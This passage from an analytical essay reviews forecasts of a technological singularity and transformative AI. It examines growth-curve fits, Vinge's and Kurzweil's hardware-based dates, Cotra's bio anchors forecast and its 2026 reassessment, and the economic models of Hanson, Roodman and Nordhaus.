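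The forecasts are also not fully independent. Panov and Schmidhuber drew on similar events, and if Fomin is right, the human part of Panov's list follows the same growth as von Foerster's curve. Vinge's window is more independent because it rests on computer hardware. Other surveys count the same forecasts again. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, suggests a singularity around 2040 after listing estimates that include Vinge's, von Foerster's and Kurzweil's. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, claims that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently arrived at a date around the middle of this century. Korotayev objects that Snooks, the Australian, calculated no date, that Kurzweil, the American, never extrapolated the hyperbola mathematically, and that Panov's answer was 2004.

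Another danger is choosing the method after seeing the answer. The historian Henry Adams tried a similar calculation in 1909 and got 1921 by one version and 2025 by another. The 2025 date looks like an early forecast in the cluster around 2030 only if one ignores the 1921 date.

Turchin's conclusion is more modest than the table suggests. He was looking for the earliest plausible date for dangerous AI, and estimated a 10% chance that it would arrive before 2030. He also used hardware trends, expert surveys and a version of Gott's rule, so his case doesn't depend on the hyperbolas agreeing.

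### Speeding up or slowing down

According to Korotayev, Modis concluded from his own milestones that complexity was growing fastest around 2000 and would grow more slowly afterwards. Growth on a logistic (S-shaped) curve is fastest at the midpoint, when half of the total is still to come, so on this view there would be many more discoveries, but at a falling rate. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* contrasts this with Kurzweil's forecast of ever faster change.

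A single logistic curve can't describe the whole list when plotted against calendar time, because it starts out as an exponential, and an exponential fits the list badly. A chain of shorter S-curves could fit much better, but it would be compatible with a future with or without a singularity. Heylighen describes a model in which successive S-curves become ever shorter and steeper and end in a singularity.

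Korotayev agrees with Modis, despite having calculated 2027 and 2029. He thinks those dates mark a change from acceleration to slowdown, and that the slowdown has already begun. His main evidence is that population stopped following a hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, half a century before the singularity in the formula. He also cites studies that find slower economic and technological growth in recent decades. The argument from population would be much weaker if AI took over research, as in Alexander's scenario.

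In the HSE University interview *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania*, Korotayev said that a singularity had already occurred in 2018 and that the world was now decelerating. He expected another wave of acceleration to begin in 2030 and to reach its own singularity in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. Faster technological progress in the 2030s would therefore fit both his forecast and Kurzweil's, and only a later slowdown could distinguish them.

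## Dates from computer hardware: Vinge's 2005 to 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045

The speed and price of computers are easier to check than a list of milestones, which depends on who compiles it. From the 1980s onwards, several forecasters used these figures to date human-level AI. They estimated how much computing a human brain does, extended the trend in hardware until machines could match it, and assumed that the software would be ready at about the same time. Vernor Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 and Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045 both come from this kind of reasoning, as does the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Later data show where Cotra's forecast went wrong.

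### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge (1993), a mathematician at San Diego State University and a novelist, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly after. He saw four routes: computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own, large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might join people to computers so closely that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

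The first three routes depend mostly on better hardware. Hardware had improved very steadily for decades, and Vinge based his date largely on that trend. AI enthusiasts had been predicting results "within thirty years" for three decades, so he gave calendar dates instead, saying he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

He gave no calculation, but he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had made one. Moravec began with the retina because engineers had already written programs that do some of its work, such as detecting edges and motion. In a 1998 version, he estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching all of it would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

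Vinge also described a workshop in August 1992 at which most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware equal to the brain was ten to forty years away. That range, 2002 to 2032, is nearly the same as Vinge's window. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority thought single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed, which would leave computers short by a factor of up to ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first minority should have expected parity around 2007 and the second around 2042.

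Vinge expected the software to be difficult too, with many false starts, so he thought intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He doesn't seem to have added any years for this. If hardware could match the brain as late as 2032, and the software takes longer, then 2030 is too early for the end of his window.

### The software problem

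Vinge returned to the forecast several times and never changed its dates. In notes from 2003, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still called it reasonable. But he added what he now thought was the strongest argument against a singularity, that people might build powerful enough hardware and never learn to organise it into a mind. He expressed this as a half-serious law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power.

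Under this law, if hardware keeps doubling at a steady rate, software improves by only a fixed amount each year. Even if better software sped up hardware design in direct proportion, hardware would grow double-exponentially, as in one version of Kendiukhov's model, and there would be no date at which growth became infinite.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, imagined what would happen if the software problem were not solved. Large projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Nobody can make use of faster chips, so demand falls, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) ends without any physical limit stopping it. He pictured old enthusiasts in 2040 wandering around care homes and asking where the singularity is.

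He thought the threats of war and environmental damage would remain in that case, and that humanity's chances of surviving the century might get worse. He sketched three possible futures for those who did survive: a return to nuclear confrontation, a long golden age, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, he considered the last the most probable. His main advice was to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. But he still thought the singularity was the most likely future that avoided catastrophe.

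The early symptoms on his list have not appeared. Demand for advanced chips has risen enormously, because AI companies found that larger networks trained with more computing power perform better.

Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, again kept to 2030. He thought hardware was progressing as Moravec had projected, since the fastest computers had reached petaflops speeds, or 10^15 calculations a second. That is about ten times Moravec's estimate for the brain, yet nobody had anything close to human-level AI. These speeds therefore supported the hardware trend but were evidence against using it alone to date AI. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, ten years after Vinge's window closes.

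Vinge was also confident because so many projects might lead to a singularity. By 2010 his list of possible routes included "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors, and he wrote that he seemed to be watching "not a trend, but an avalanche". Having several routes improves the odds, but less than if the routes were independent. In his 2003 notes he pointed out that even the biological route depends indirectly on hardware, so a hardware slowdown would have delayed every route.

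### What must happen by the end of 2030

Vinge's forecast is right if someone creates a greater-than-human intelligence by 31 December 2030. Much depends on how strictly one defines such an intelligence. In 1993 he wrote that every improvement in access to information is, in a sense, an increase over natural intelligence, and that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard, superhuman intelligence existed before 2005, the start of his forecast range. In 2007 and 2010 he used a far stricter definition, creatures that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension".

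As of December 2026, no machine meets the strict definition. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, meaning that they complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. On METR's coding tasks, they usually match or beat the people tested. But the definition covers "every dimension", so a machine that was better than any scientist but worse than an ordinary manager at running a long project would not qualify. Vinge's forecast has four years left to run. He was right that no machine would meet the strict definition before 2005.

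Vinge's claim about the end of the human era is harder to test. In 1993 he wondered what the world would be like a month or two after the event, or perhaps a day or two. By 2003 he distinguished a hard takeoff, lasting a few hundred hours, from a soft one lasting decades or more than a century. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, thought people might even disagree about when a soft takeoff began and ended. "Shortly after" could mean two weeks or a hundred years. The end of the human era could mean extinction, which he listed as one possibility, but he also described it as humankind passing from centre stage.

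### Kurzweil's billion

Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes with more arithmetic. He set it out in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the steps:

1. A human brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second. Ten billion brains, a round number for humanity, perform 10^26.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys hardware that performs 10^17 calculations a second.
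3. By 2030 the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, ten times as much as in 2005. That is a billion purchases of $1,000.
4. The computers built in one year therefore perform 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations a second, as many as all human brains together.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations a second. One year's computers then perform 10^35, a billion times as many as all human brains.

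Kurzweil placed the singularity at the fifth step. He thought that matching human brains in the early 2030s would not expand intelligence enough to count, but that exceeding them a billionfold would.

AI Impacts could find no reason for Kurzweil's factor of a billion. It might serve as an upper limit, a point by which something disruptive should surely have happened, but that leaves unexplained why building computers equal to all of humanity in a single year would leave society much as it was. The group also noticed that Kurzweil counted the computers built each year when he needed the total in use. At the fivefold annual growth he expected, the total is about a quarter larger than the latest year's output, which changes the date by two months.

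A bigger problem is that the computing power $1,000 buys has to grow by a factor of a billion in about 13 years between the second and fifth steps, which means doubling every five months. The table starts from parity in 2032, keeps spending at $1 trillion a year, and shows when each possible threshold would arrive at three rates of improvement.

| Year's new computers, compared with all human brains | Doubling every 5 months (Kurzweil) | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2.5 years |
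|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2032 | 2032 | 2032 |
| 1,000 times | 2036 | 2042 | 2057 |
| 1 million times | 2041 | 2052 | 2082 |
| 1 billion times | 2045 | 2062 | 2107 |

The choice of threshold is arbitrary, but at Kurzweil's pace it moves the date by at most 13 years. It matters far more at slower rates. The last column uses the rate that Cotra assumed in 2020 from recent trends, which turned out to be close to the actual rate. Even if the world spent a hundred times as much on computers, which is roughly its entire economic output, the date of 2107 would be only 17 years earlier. With realistic prices, Kurzweil's own method therefore doesn't give 2045.

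### The separate date of 2029

Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2029, as measured by the Turing test, which a computer passes if it converses so well that judges take it for a person. He has a $20,000 bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. He accepted that hardware alone would not be enough, and argued that the software would come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were each doubling about once a year.

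Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disagreed. He thought progress in understanding the mind runs into a "complexity brake", because scientists need more specialised knowledge the deeper they go. AI Impacts adds that Kurzweil never converted the growth in brain data into a date for the software, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready when the hardware was. Neither side's view of neuroscience turned out to matter much, because developers built today's AI by training large networks on large amounts of data, without first working out how the brain works. Kurzweil could therefore win his bet even though he was wrong about how AI would be developed.

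In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in June 2024, Kurzweil kept both dates: 2029 for AI as intelligent as a person, and 2045 for the merger of humans and machines. A few days later he told the Observer, "We are going to expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045". In 2005 he had set the threshold at a billionfold. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but he seems more committed to the date than to the number he derived it from.

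The 16-year gap between his dates also fits badly with Good's argument. If machines match people in 2029 and can then design better machines, it's unclear why the transformation should take until 2045. If they can't design better machines, a billionfold increase in computing may not produce it at all. The outcome of the 2029 forecast will therefore be weak evidence about the 2045 one.

### Eighty-nine out of 108

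Many people take Kurzweil's dates seriously because of his earlier predictions. In 2010 the science journalist John Rennie examined that record in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil had counted 108 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and he scored them himself:

| Kurzweil's verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Entirely correct by the end of 2009 | 89 |
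| Essentially correct (true within a few years) | 13 |
| Partially correct | 3 |
| About ten years off | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 |

The top two rows make up 94% of the total, but some of the 89 look doubtful. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common, and said in 2010 that they were. Rennie cited a market survey forecasting that they would have only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest even by 2015. Kurzweil had also predicted eyeglass displays that project images into the eye, and counted this as correct because some existed. He had written that people would typically carry at least a dozen networked computers on their bodies, which almost nobody did. He had expected the US economy and stock market to grow continuously until 2019, and Rennie could not tell how Kurzweil had scored that prediction after the financial crisis.

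Kurzweil replied to an earlier critic, the blogger Michael Anissimov, who had listed seven apparent failures. He said it was unfair to pick seven of his 108 predictions, and that reviews should be free of bias and of "myopic" readings of his words. He also pointed out that he had never said the displays would be common. The complaint about selection is fair, because seven failures out of 108 would still be a good record. His defence of the displays is weaker, because he asked critics not to read him too literally and then relied on his literal wording. A prediction that comes true as soon as a few examples exist is also little help with timing.

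Kurzweil's answer to Rennie began with the word "foolproof", which the magazine admitted an editor had inserted into the article by mistake, but that doesn't affect the disputed items. Rennie thought Kurzweil very good on trends, particularly over the near term. But the 2009 predictions looked ten years ahead, while 2045 was forty years away when he chose it. If a prediction that comes true a few years late is "essentially correct", nobody could mark the 2029 forecast wrong on his scale until well into the 2030s.

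### The fast-thinking dog

Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates compare calculations per second, which are not the same as ability. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made this objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) using the example of a dog, which is unlikely to play chess however fast it thinks. He adapted the example from Vinge, who had asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. Vinge used it to distinguish "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from a mind of a better kind. Walsh left out Vinge's qualification that the answer might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

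The objection works well against the fourth step in Kurzweil's calculation, because a year's production of chips may perform as many operations as humanity's brains without being able to do anything that people do. It works less well against modern AI, where extra computing does more than speed up a finished program. Developers use it to train larger networks on more data, which makes the system more capable and is the equivalent of rewiring the dog in Vinge's analogy. Walsh acknowledged in 2016 that the recent gains in speech and image recognition had come largely this way.

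Walsh also argued that a system can become very good at a task without getting any better at learning. Deep learning systems had learned to recognise speech, but human researchers had made all the improvements to deep learning itself. That was true when he wrote it, but the argument will weaken as AI does more of that research.

He himself expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056, which is close to Kurzweil's date of 2045. But he doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, because he thought people might have to program much of the superhuman intelligence "painfully ourselves".

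### Training a brain

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a computer could run something like a brain. Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, instead estimated when developers could afford to train one. It forecast "transformative AI", which she defined in the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that makes economic growth ten times as fast, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

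Her unit was the total number of calculations needed for training, using the algorithms of 2020. Since no one knew this number, she took several comparisons from biology and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises them:

| Biological anchor | What it assumes | Median calculations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
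| Short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, learning from brief tasks | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, but only as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As short horizon, with tasks of roughly 20 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | As short horizon, with tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
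| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The "horizon" is the amount of experience a system needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A guess at the next word can be checked almost at once, but a decision about a long project may take months to judge, so each lesson requires far more computing. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in the model. For the evolution anchor, she assumed about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each with a nervous system about as powerful as a small worm's.

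She then estimated when someone could pay for the training. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest national economy. The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050.

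Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, called this the best available method for making a best guess. Cotra was more guarded in *Draft report on AI timelines*, describing the specific numbers as "very much in flux".

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 and raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. One reason was that she now thought AI able to do most AI research would be enough, a lower bar than AI able to do most science. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and deep learning had kept improving with scale. Some readers found it odd that her yearly probability fell from almost 4% in the late 2030s to 1% in the 2040s. She replied that spending on training could not keep rising at its current rate, so progress would slow if the boom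 ended without transformative AI.

### An error in the growth rate

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of the model's assumptions with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but she expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3. "Effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference.

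GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 calculations to train. The medium-horizon anchor is about 11.5 powers of ten higher.

| Growth in effective compute | Reaches the medium-horizon anchor |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year (Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025) | 2049 |
| 3.6-fold a year (the growth she expected, by Alexander's account) | 2041 |
| 10.7-fold a year (measured) | 2031 |

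Crox got a similar answer, human-level AI in 2030, when he put the measured growth into a later version of the model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The short and long horizons differ by a factor of 100,000, a gap that takes 13 years to cover at the slowest growth rate in the table and five at the fastest.

Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on one study of image recognition, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. It found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because she thought progress on narrow tests would overstate progress on something as broad as transformative AI. Later research suggested instead that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be discovered. Cotra had written that she spent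 less time on this part of the model than on any other.

Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method because he distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to make them irrelevant before 2050. Astral Codex Ten gives him credit for expecting AI sooner, but notes that no such approach has appeared and that progress has stayed smooth enough to measure in Cotra's units. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research argued that the model was too confident because Cotra used single values for the rates of progress where she should have used ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider central.

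The corrected date of 2030 also needs caution because it relies on growth measured during a spending boom. If that growth slows, the date moves back towards the 2040s. The 2030 date is only when someone could afford the training, and the economy would not immediately start doubling every two and a half years.

Cotra now bases her forecasts on what AI systems can do. In January 2026 she gave a 5% chance that some AI would outperform the world's leading expert in every field by the end of the year, which is close to what Vinge's forecast requires. Her median forecast for the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she thought AI would probably still be unable to write a paper from scratch for a leading mathematics journal. Within two months, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative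 and guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is closer to her first forecast, although the tasks had changed. She gave a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI research during 2026 and thought this much more likely within three to five years, a period that ends just after Vinge's window.

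## Dates from economic growth: Hanson, Roodman and Nordhaus

Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on the economy, and a change that large should show up in the growth figures. Three researchers have looked for dates in the economic record, and their answers range from "overdue" to after 2100. Robin Hanson, the economist who criticised Yudkowsky's shrinking intervals, divided history into eras of steady growth and asked when the next one would begin. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbola with random shocks to 12,000 years of world output. The Yale economist William Nordhaus listed the signs that should appear in economic statistics before a singularity and checked for them.

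### Hanson's eras

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, saw long stretches of exponential growth separated by rare changes of pace, rather than the one continuous acceleration that von Foerster and Panov saw. He took DeLong's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest figures and extended the series back to two million BC. Three exponentials in sequence fitted it with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The exponentials have an advantage in this comparison because they have more adjustable parameters. Hanson also added the growth of animal brains as an earlier era, though brain size is not a measure of economic output.

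| Era | Doubling time | Doublings | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 16 | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 8.9 | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 9.2 by 2000 | 144 times |

The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson's equation blends the old and new economies gradually, and 6.3 years is the doubling time of the industrial part, which the whole economy eventually approaches.

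To forecast the next era, Hanson assumed that it would differ from industry about as much as earlier eras differed from one another. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The forecast date comes from the number of doublings an era lasts, and it depends heavily on what one counts.

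| What Hanson assumes | Start of the next era |
|---|---|
| Output doubles as often as it did under farming or foraging | 1976 or 1996 |
| Output doubles as often as brain size did | 2072 |
| Only the industrial part counts, from 2020, when it overtakes the old economy | 2067, 2075 or 2120 |
| Output doubles as often as in earlier eras, in a simpler model that adds four exponentials | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 |

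In the third row, 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years each take 48 years, which leads from 2020 to about 2068. The simpler model in the last row also gives a much wider range for the new doubling time, from under three weeks to four years. Hanson preferred the blended model, but the simpler one did better when he tested both on data up to 1900. It forecast that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, while the blended model forecast 22-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold.

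Hanson restated the argument in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He counted ten doublings of the world economy in the industrial era so far, so the next era was either overdue or, if the industrial era lasts for 16 doublings, due around 2075. The world economy would then double in "a week to a month". But he gave the current doubling time as 15 years and the past speed-ups as 60-fold to 250-fold, which implies a new doubling time of three weeks to three months. Six more doublings of 15 years would also end in 2098, not 2075. His figures are consistent only if industrial growth speeds up on its own, as in the blended model.

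Growth has so far fallen short of the blended model, which puts the 2020 rate halfway between farming's 0.1% a year and industry's 11%, or about 5.5%. The actual rate was 2.9% just before the pandemic and has been roughly 3% since. The industrial economy may never reach the doubling time from which Hanson derived his figure of about two weeks.

The forecast is also hard to test because there are so few past transitions to learn from. A reader of Hanson's blog post *Testing My Growth Model* objected that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, since most people who heard it will die before anyone can check it. Hanson was sometimes more cautious. In the abstract of another version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

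### How long the next era would last

By the same reasoning, the length of a growth era can be estimated by multiplying its doubling time by its number of doublings. Farming's 7.6 doublings took about 7,000 years, while the same number at 2.3 weeks each would take four months.

| Doubling time | After 7.6 doublings | After 16 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 weeks | 10 weeks | 21 weeks |
| 2.3 weeks | 17 weeks | 37 weeks |
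| 1 month | 8 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 years | 12 years | 25 years |

In the blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson expects the economy to go from its present pace to doubling every month or faster within five years, and then to keep that pace for only "a year or so before something else changes". He thinks the workers of that era will probably be computer copies of human brains, and such minds could run much faster than ours. At a thousand times human speed, they would experience that calendar year as a thousand years.

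The last row of the table comes from a different method, Hanson's economic model of machine intelligence. In this model, growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, or one doubling every year and a half. That is a tenfold speed-up, whereas his historical pattern suggests more than a hundredfold. The era would then last decades instead of months, so the shorter estimate depends on extrapolating from three past speed-ups, not on an account of how the new economy would work.

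An era ends when growth changes pace, as the farming era did when industry overtook it, so the rule does not predict whether civilisation survives. If every later era were also about 150 times shorter than the one before, a four-month era would be followed by one lasting less than a day, and all the rest would fit into the next few minutes. The eras would then converge on a finite date, much like Panov's revolutions. Hanson calls an infinite series of this kind unreasonable and expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

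### Roodman's random hyperbola

Holden Karnofsky, in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, says the explosive pace of the past two centuries could reflect either a new era or continuous acceleration. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, worked out the second possibility. His equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + d·Y) dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW.

Y is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The first term is growth from reinvesting output, and B measures how much that growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. The second term is gain or loss at a constant rate, such as loss from wear and tear. The third term adds random shocks, such as plagues, wars or early inventions, where dW is a tiny random step and σ sets its size. Without the last two terms, this is the hyperbolic equation with e = B.

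In Roodman's equation, a random shock that shrinks the economy, such as a plague, also slows its later growth, so errors do not simply scatter around a fixed curve. Roodman could run the equation thousands of times to see how widely histories with the same starting point diverged. He chose the form of the shock term mainly because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misjudge how random history is.

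For output since 10,000 BC, he estimated B at 0.55, give or take 0.05. This means that the growth rate doubles each time output grows 3.5-fold. With s = 0.000147 and output in 2019 of $73,640 billion (in 1990 dollars), growth should have been

0.000147 × 73,640^0.552 = 7.1% a year.

The time to infinity is then 1/(0.552 × 0.071), or about 25 years, which puts the date at 2045. With the random shocks included, Roodman's median is 2047. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plainer account, he gives a 95% range of 16 years either side.

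Roodman had hoped that the randomness would make infinity merely possible, but the model put the chance of avoiding it at about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the equation is true, so it doesn't measure the real chance of an explosion. The median date also depends on the choice of data. Using yearly figures after 1950 instead of one per decade gives 2073, and starting a million years ago gives 2041 or 2060. The same equation fitted to population alone gives 2175.

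### The growth that did not come

The fitted equation matches the long record well, but not recent growth. The table compares growth in each decade, calculated from Roodman's data, with the rate his equation implies given output at the start of that decade. All rates are continuously compounded.

| Decade | Actual growth per year | Roodman's equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| 1960s | 4.9% | 2.2% |
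| 1970s | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980s | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 1990s | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| 2000s | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 2010s | 3.5% | 6.0% |

Economic growth peaked in the 1960s, but the equation requires it to keep rising. Output was at first above the equation's path, which hid the problem for a time, as with von Foerster's population curve. Output has since fallen further and further behind. The equation implies that growth would now be about 10% a year and output almost 90% higher than in 2019. Growth has actually been roughly 3% a year, so output is only about a quarter higher.

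As a result, the forecast date has moved later. With data only up to 2000, Roodman's median was 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data moved it 16 years later, to 2047. Keeping his value of B but starting from today's actual growth of 3% puts infinity 60 years away, in about 2087. That date may be too late if the current slowdown is temporary, but it is 40 years after Roodman's because his forecast assumes faster growth than the world has actually had.

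Roodman himself reports that, relative to his model, growth was surprisingly fast in the nineteenth-century boom and has been surprisingly slow since 1990, which suggests that growth comes in long waves that the equation can't reproduce. He doesn't expect infinite output, because new technology takes time to spread, people would change how much they save and invest, and the economy depends on a limited flow of energy from the sun and the Earth's interior. When he added natural resources that growth could use up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

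He concludes that the long-run economy is less stable than standard theory assumes and could rise or fall sharply. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a new explosion in growth. These claims are much weaker than the 2047 date but better supported.

Roodman's case against the standard forecast is also stronger than the failed growth-rate predictions suggest. In the textbook model, growth is steady because economists assume that technology improves at a constant rate. If investment can also improve technology, growth is steady only in a special case. Yet US income per head has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even as population growth fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. Roodman finds this steadiness harder to explain than acceleration. A rising share of people doing research may have made up for slower population growth.

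The larger problem with his date is that the equation assumes Kremer's loop between output and population still works. AI might restart the loop, as Alexander argued, but the equation can't be used to predict when, so 2047 isn't a forecast of when AI will arrive.

### Nordhaus's tests

Hanson and Roodman extrapolated from the past, whereas Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked what would have to be true of the present economy for growth to take off. Computing had been getting cheaper by about 53% a year since 1940, yet overall growth had not accelerated. Nordhaus's explanation is that the fast-improving part of the economy takes over only if people and firms can readily replace labour, energy and materials with information. Otherwise, spending shifts towards whatever stays scarce, and further progress in computing matters less and less.

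Suppose productivity rises by 10% a year in information and by 1% elsewhere, and information starts with 10% of spending. Overall productivity growth then starts at 1.9% a year. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers switch to whatever becomes cheaper (unrelated to Roodman's σ). The ratio of spending on information to other spending changes by (σ − 1) × 9% a year.

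| σ | Information's share after 49 years | Overall productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.1% |

The same technology can therefore speed growth up or leave it slower than before, depending on whether σ is above or below 1.

Nordhaus derived seven tests from this idea and applied them mainly to US data, and five failed. For example, growth in productivity and wages should have been accelerating, but it was slowing. Capital goods other than computers should have become much cheaper, but their prices were falling only slowly. The stock of capital should have been growing relative to output, but it was shrinking.

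Two tests passed. Capital's share of income was rising, as it should if machines are replacing workers, and information technology was becoming a larger part of the capital stock. But both changes were slow. Capital's share was rising by roughly half a percentage point a year, so it would take about a century to approach 100%, and the information technology trend would take more than a century. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and these trends put it no earlier than about 2100. He published the final version in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021.

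Nordhaus's tests are good at detecting a gradual takeover by machines but might give little warning of a sudden one. Hanson compares the jobs that only people can do to land above a rising sea of machine ability. If many of those jobs lie at nearly the same height, machines could improve for decades while taking few of them, then take many at once. Capital's share of income would rise slowly until shortly before that. Nordhaus's results are therefore evidence that the takeover had not begun, but weaker evidence about when it might begin.

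### The dispute over explosive growth

In 1965 the computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon predicted that computers would do anything a person can do, but that productivity would not rise much faster. Nordhaus thinks these two predictions conflict, because machines that could do anything a person can would greatly accelerate growth.

Tom Davidson makes the modern case for explosive growth, meaning growth in world output of more than 30% a year, in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* If machines can replace workers, more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital, and the supply of people no longer limits growth. Wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, by Hanson's estimate, so removing that limit would affect most of the economy. Factories can also make machine workers much faster than parents can raise and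 educate children.

Improving technology adds a second loop. Roodman illustrates it with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With the same pattern of investment in the next generation, every input triples and output reaches 36. One more round takes it to 1,764, so output has grown by factors of 4, 9 and 49 in successive generations.

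Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* replies that such results rest on a knife edge. Suppose that machines do all the work and that capital K grows according to

dK/dt = c·K^α.

An α of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and a higher α gives a finite-time singularity. If α is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns gradually slow growth. The foundation argues that Davidson and the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu get explosive growth because their values of α are above 1.

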